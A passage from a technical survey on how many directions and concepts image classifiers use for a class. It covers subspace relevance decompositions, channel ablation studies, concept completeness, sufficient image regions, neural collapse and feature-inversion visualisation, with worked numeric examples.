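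One extension, HU-MCD, uses a general-purpose segmentation model to find regions, then clusters their features. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a competing method based on sparse autoencoders, reports that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane tail" and "sky", but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes and has no formal measure of how a concept relates to the class. Clear outlines make a concept easier to name, but they also tie it to one region, which may contain two reasons for the prediction.

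### Different divisions, same total

We can't use conservation to determine which division is right, because random perpendicular subspaces that fill the layer also satisfy it. For the dial clock, with a = (4, 1) and c = (1, 0), a split along the channels gives 4 and 0, while a split along (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives 2.5 and 1.5. Both pairs add up to the logit, as do those from infinitely many other splits, and MCD allows still more by permitting any angle between the subspaces.

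The directions inside a subspace are even less certain, because R_k depends only on U_kU_kᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate the columns of U_k within the subspace. A 128-dimensional DRSA subspace therefore has a definite relevance but no preferred directions, so it makes no sense to interpret one column of U_k as a concept.

Each method adds a criterion for choosing among the possible divisions. PRCA maximises average relevance, DRSA favours high peaks in relevance and balance between subspaces, and MCD groups activations that can be reconstructed from one another. These criteria are all reasonable, but none is derived from the network itself, and a different one could give a different explanation of the same prediction. Repeating the search from other starting points, as in the experiments with sparse autoencoders, would show how stable a result is, but a stable division could still combine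 two reasons for the prediction in one subspace.

Labels can provide an outside check. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that, under the usual definitions, any subspace can count as a concept subspace, so it proposes separate measures of quality. Containment describes how the subspace represents its own concept. Purity is the error rate when a classifier uses the subspace to predict a different concept, so higher is better. Interference is how much erasing the subspace damages the representation of other concepts. For the carton class, one could check whether the shape of the box can be predicted from S4, and whether erasing S4 makes that shape harder to detect. These checks only work if someone knows and labels the concepts first.

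A division can also hide how a feature affects the logit through later layers. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to sets of neurons in several layers at once. Its basic unit is a walk, which passes through one neuron in every layer from input to output. The relevances of all walks add to 1, and the relevance of any set of neurons is the sum over the walks that pass through it.

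Suppose an early layer has a stripe channel and a colour channel, and a later layer has two channels called P and Q, with these relevances:

| | Through P | Through Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Colour | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

An analysis of the early layer alone gives stripes a relevance of 0.4. The joint values show that stripes support the class through P and count slightly against it through Q. Stripes also account for about 71% of the relevance that passes through P (0.5/0.7). Xiong and colleagues use joint values on VGG-16 to find groups of interacting channels that an analysis of one layer may miss. The values are comparable between layers because their total is always 1. But this framework also leaves open which sets of neurons to measure.

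## How many directions a class uses in trained networks

In one VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, 20 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer are enough to recognise a class almost as well as the full layer does. These channels span 20 directions, so a class needs at most about 20 directions for nearly the same accuracy, and could need as few as one. Most other studies of trained networks count something else, such as the channels that encode a concept, the concept vectors that a whole classifier needs, or the image regions that are each enough for a confident prediction.

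Three toy cases from earlier show why you can't convert one of these counts into another. "Directions" is the dimension of the class's relevant subspace, and the last column assumes that each ear, snout, clock or dog is enough on its own for the network to predict the class.

| Toy case | Channels | Directions | Concepts | Sufficient regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and snout channels added together | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
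| One clock, logit max(h₁, h₂) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Five identical dogs, one dog channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and comes from AlexNet, VGG-16 and early ResNets, so it may not hold for newer CNNs.

### Removing channels

Ablation means switching off part of a network and measuring how much worse it performs. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated a small fully connected network, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the CNNs, they set feature maps in the last three layers to zero, one after another in random order, and recorded the accuracy over all classes. Each "single direction" they removed is a channel, which is one axis of the activation space. To test other directions, they added random noise to all units at once in the fully connected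 network and the CIFAR-10 CNN.

Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster in both tests. Networks trained without shuffled labels showed the same pattern. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that generalised best lost accuracy more slowly under ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

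A network that generalises well therefore depends less on any one channel. But the accuracy curve doesn't show how many channels a class uses, because accuracy is measured over all classes and the channels are removed in random order. If a class depends on 20 particular channels, they are removed at different points along the curve, interspersed with channels that other classes depend on.

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter more. Their selectivity index compares a channel's mean activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean activity for all the others, μ_rest:

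selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A channel with a mean activation of 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 networks, a channel's selectivity correlated at −0.428 with the damage from removing it. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

However, removing one channel at a time can be misleading. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a channel the network uses has little effect if other channels carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how to avoid this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. Experiments with this method showed that selective channels aren't necessary, and that learning them sometimes makes a network worse.

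In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how removing channels affects accuracy on each class in a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. They defined accuracy as how often the network correctly told a class apart from all the others on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they set that channel alone to zero. They then removed groups of channels without retraining and tested the network on new images.

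| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Average over 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | not given |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 53.0% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 3.6 points below the full network |

The four most important channels for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so a measure like that of Morcos and colleagues would have missed the effect on "ski resort". *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already reported that individual channels matter much more for particular classes than for overall accuracy.

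The fall to 53.5% does not show that the other 492 channels lack information about ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that a class's important channels mostly correlate positively with the class, so removing them lowers its logit even on pictures of ski resorts. If the test requires "ski resort" to beat the other 364 classes, the network may stop predicting it, and a network that never predicts the class scores exactly 50%.

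The opposite test, keeping only the top 20 channels, is more informative. Those channels are enough for nearly the same accuracy, though the test doesn't show that they reproduce the logit.

### Many channels can form one direction

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of 20 channels. An ablation study would correctly show that the class depends on all 20, but the relevant subspace is a single line, as in the toy case with ears and snouts.

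In a network with a pooled linear head, a class always uses a single direction at the last convolutional layer. The VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied has a nonlinear head, so a class could use its 20 channels through one direction or several. Comparing gradients between images, as the average gradient outer product does, could show which is the case.

The number of channels a class uses also depends on the choice of axes. A logit of h₁ + h₂ uses two channels, but if we rotated the axes by 45 degrees, it would depend on only one coordinate, and the network's output would be the same.

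Individual channels seem to have some special status among the directions in a trained network's layer. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that removing a channel had effects more concentrated on particular classes than removing a randomly rotated direction, though the difference in overall accuracy was small. Channels probably differ from other directions partly because the ReLU acts on each channel separately, so training doesn't treat all directions alike. The result gives some support to looking for reasons in single channels, but it doesn't show that each reason occupies just one channel.

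### How many channels encode a concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) counted how many channels it takes to recognise a concept such as "dog" or "wood", rather than an output class. They used 1,189 concepts from the Broden collection and worked mostly with AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

For classification, they averaged each feature map over its locations and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the image contained the concept. They then trained a new classifier on only the F channels with the largest weights and measured how performance changed with F. For segmentation, they trained a weighted sum of thresholded activations to predict which pixels belonged to the concept. This was possible for the 682 concepts with outlines.

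| Task | Type of concept | Channels at which performance levelled off or peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Materials and parts | 8 |
| Segmentation | Objects | 16 |
| Segmentation | Colours | 128 |
| Classification | Scenes | about 15 |
| Classification | Most other types | 50 or fewer |

In this layer, a combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification. The exceptions seem largely due to a lack of data. Of the 133 concepts for which combining channels didn't help classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

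These results are evidence against one channel per concept, but not for several directions per concept. The classifier takes a weighted sum of F channels, so it always represents a concept by a single direction, however many channels it uses. If a concept needed two directions, the only sign would be lower accuracy.

The weights are also read-out weights, so they have the problem that Haufe and colleagues described. Some channels may only cancel a disturbance, as in the heartbeat example, so the counts may overstate how many channels respond to the concept itself.

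We also can't multiply the channels per concept by the number of concepts in a class, because concepts share channels. One AlexNet channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A component map for that channel alone would show where a torso is, but not which animal it belongs to. Finally, the study measures what a classifier can read from the layer, and a class's logit may not use all of it.

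### How many concept vectors preserve the accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a network's accuracy survives if the head receives only concept scores. To get the scores, they take the dot product of each activation vector with each concept vector, set low values to zero and rescale the rest. A small trained network, g, then rebuilds the layer's activations from the scores, and the original head classifies the result. The completeness score is

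η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the accuracy of this detour, A_network is the normal accuracy and A_guess is the accuracy of guessing. With 50 classes, a network accuracy of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.83 from the concept scores, η = (0.83 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.92.

They applied the method to an Inception-V3 network that distinguishes 50 kinds of animals with an accuracy of 0.9. They trained the concept vectors to make completeness high, rather than finding concepts first and scoring them afterwards. The training also kept the vectors different from one another and close to similar image patches. They started with 70 vectors and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings.

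The 53 concept vectors are for all 50 classes together, or about one per class. If the head is linear, the 50 class weight vectors already determine all 50 logits. Leaving aside the thresholding and rescaling, we would therefore expect about this many vectors even if each class used a single direction.

Classes can share vectors. One vector that seemed to stand for grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another, which seemed to stand for an oval head with large black eyes, was shared by rabbits, squirrels and weasels. A rabbit prediction may therefore combine several reasons, even though there are barely more vectors than classes.

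A text experiment shows even more clearly that a complete set of concept vectors need not be the smallest one. Four vectors reached a completeness of 0.97 for a CNN that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between two logits, so one direction would be enough with a linear head.

Completeness is also less closely tied to the network than conservation is. It measures accuracy against the true labels, so predictions from the concept scores could be as accurate as the network's but wrong on different inputs. And because g can be nonlinear, high completeness shows that the concept scores contain the information needed to predict the labels, but not that the head adds the concepts up.

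The measure does handle one case that most of the methods in earlier sections cannot. Suppose an image belongs to the class if it contains exactly one of two shapes. Knowing whether one of the shapes is present predicts the class no better than guessing, so each concept has a completeness of 0 on its own, but together they have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to split this total, which gives each concept ½.

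They also built a dataset in which the labels depended on 5 of 15 shapes, and used each method to find five vectors. Participants looked at the image patches closest to each vector and identified all five shapes with the method trained for completeness, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA and 3.8 with k-means. This is good evidence that training for completeness can recover the right concepts, but they gave each method the correct number of concepts in advance.

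### Regions that are each enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) counted regions of the image in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that VGG could classify on their own. A set is sufficient if the probability of the class is at least 90% of its value for the whole image when everything else is blacked out. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

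About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, or a fifth of the image. Choosing patches by their Grad-CAM values found such a set for only about 50%, partly because Grad-CAM ranks each patch once, while the search runs the network on many combinations of patches.

It is less clear how many separate sufficient regions an image has. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions for VGG and 1.73 for ResNet-50, with 2 as the most common number for VGG, and they conclude that images tend to have about two. But another of their tables, for the same search on VGG, lists 79% of images with one region, 15% with two and 3% with three or four. By those percentages, the most common number is 1 and the average is about 1.2. Some images have several sufficient regions in both sets of results, but it is unclear whether such images are typical.

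An image can have several sufficient regions even if the class uses only one direction and the head is linear. Suppose a linear head adds 5 to the class's logit for each of two regions, and the only rival class has a logit of 0. The whole image has a logit of 10 and a probability of 0.99995. One region alone has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.993, so each region is sufficient. Halving the logit barely changes the probability because the softmax saturates. The two regions could have identical activation vectors, for example if they show two dogs of the same breed. A single sufficient region could also involve several directions, for example if it contains both an ear and a snout.

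Sufficient regions show whether one region is enough for the prediction, which a heatmap hides. If each region adds only 1.5, the probability is 0.95 for the whole image and 0.82 for one region alone. That is 86% of the full value, which is too low to count as sufficient, so both regions are needed. After rescaling, the heatmap looks the same as in the first case, where one region was enough.

Shitole and colleagues display these relationships as a structured attention graph, or SAG. The graph has up to three sufficient regions at the top. Versions of each region with one more patch removed appear below it, labelled with the network's probability for the class. One graph helped explain why VGG classified a seashore picture as "shopping cart". A fence by the water gave that class a probability of 52%, and the fence and its reflection gave it more than 83%.

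A user study tested SAGs on 60 students, in three groups of 20. The students saw two versions of an image with different parts hidden and chose the one the network would classify more confidently. Out of 10 questions, they answered an average of 8.6 correctly with SAGs, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 with the heatmap methods I-GOS and Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that neither heatmap made a significant difference compared with no explanation, while SAGs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%.

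The difference is large, but the task favours SAGs because the graphs show what happens to the probability when patches disappear. Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly without this feature, though they remained significantly above the scores with Grad-CAM. The study shows that people benefit from seeing how regions combine, but it didn't test whether separating directions within a region would also help.

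### Neural collapse

The strongest reported tendency for a class to use few directions appears late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after they classified all their training images correctly. The features entering the final linear layer then moved towards their class average, until images of the same class had almost the same features. This is called neural collapse.

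The class averages also spread out as evenly as possible. Once the overall average is subtracted, they have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1) for K classes. With 10 classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The final layer's weights align with these averages, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes in its summary of the phenomenon.

This alignment creates another special case in which a class's read-out direction matches its pattern. In a fully collapsed network with a pooled linear head, the class weights w and the pattern α both point from the overall average to the class average.

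A prediction can still have several reasons under neural collapse, because collapse concerns the pooled features, which are averages over locations. For example, one dog image might have activation vectors (4, 0) at the ear and (0, 4) at the snout, and another might have the ear and snout in swapped positions. Both images have the average (2, 2), so the class has collapsed perfectly, but separate maps for the two channels still distinguish the ear from the snout. In VGG-16, collapse is even less directly connected to heatmaps, because the features that collapse come from a fully connected layer above the layer that Grad-CAM uses.

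The collapse also occurs mainly on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does not hold on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images coincided with worse performance on new ones. People usually want explanations for new images, where the features of a class still vary.

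### Variation that remains within a class

Even on training images, the small variation that remains within a class can be highly structured. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels until it converged. The features of each pair appeared to have collapsed, but clustering them without labels recovered the original ten classes.

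The network's features therefore still separate the merged classes, although the training labels never required this. But the class score may not depend on the difference. Suppose two merged classes have the features (10, 0.3) and (10, 0.1), and the weights for the merged class are (1, 0). Clustering separates the two perfectly, yet both have a logit of 10. A method that finds directions from the activations alone could wrongly attribute the prediction to the second feature.

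Two papers measure variation in earlier layers by intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a cloud of points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) finds that the estimated dimension of single ImageNet classes increases over the layers of pretrained CNNs. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) uses samples of 500 images on AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and finds with all three of its estimators that the dimension rises through the intermediate layers and falls towards the output.

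The rise in estimated dimension within single classes is compatible with neural collapse. Collapse concerns how far the points of a class spread, while the estimator used for single classes depends only on ratios of distances between neighbours. Shrinking a cloud of points to a thousandth of its size doesn't change these ratios, so the estimated dimension stays the same.

Intrinsic dimension isn't a count of directions either. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point, but they span two directions. Like clustering, the estimate also includes variation that doesn't affect the logit. These results suggest that a class has plenty of internal structure for several directions to describe, but they don't show how much of it the head uses.

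### Turning altered feature maps back into images

Another approach is to change the activations along a direction and see how an image generated from them changes. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a natural-looking image whose feature maps resemble a given set. It does this for the last layer before pooling in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2.

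To visualise a concept, they reduce its part of every activation vector to 25% and generate images from both the original and the altered feature maps. Both images start from the same random seed, so differences between them should come from the alteration. They repeat this with five seeds and plot the median difference at each pixel. For photos of indigo buntings, they used MCD to divide ConvNeXt's features into three subspaces. The differences appeared mainly in the sky and background for one subspace, the bird's head and breast for another, and the branches and leaves for the third.

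These subspaces can each have many dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show what a single direction does. The same procedure would work for a single direction, given by a unit vector u, by replacing a with a − 0.75(u·a)u. With a linear head, this changes a location's contribution to the logit in proportion to (u·a)(u·w). If u points along (1, −1), the dog's activation vector at the ear changes from (3, 1) to (2.25, 1.75). The generated ear might look more like a snout, but with w = (1, 1) the contribution to the logit is still 4. A visible change shows that the layer encodes something, but we have to check the logit to see whether the class uses it.

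For the comparison to be meaningful, the generated images must also match the features closely. Neukirch and colleagues checked this with unaltered feature maps. Similarity is the median cosine similarity between the original activation vectors and those of the generated image, and the last column is the share of images that kept their top predicted class.

| Network | Similarity | Same top prediction |
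|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% |

For ResNet-50, the top prediction changed in 37% of cases before any concept was altered. The effect of altering a concept would have to be distinguishable from this error. The generator also tends to produce natural-looking images, so weakening the features of a bird's head may change its breast as well. The difference map would then show correlations that the generator learned, along with the contents of the subspace.

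Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, possibly because strengthening produces activations larger than any in the generator's training data. They acknowledge as a limitation that their method does not check for such unusual feature maps. Each network and layer also needs its own generator, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs.
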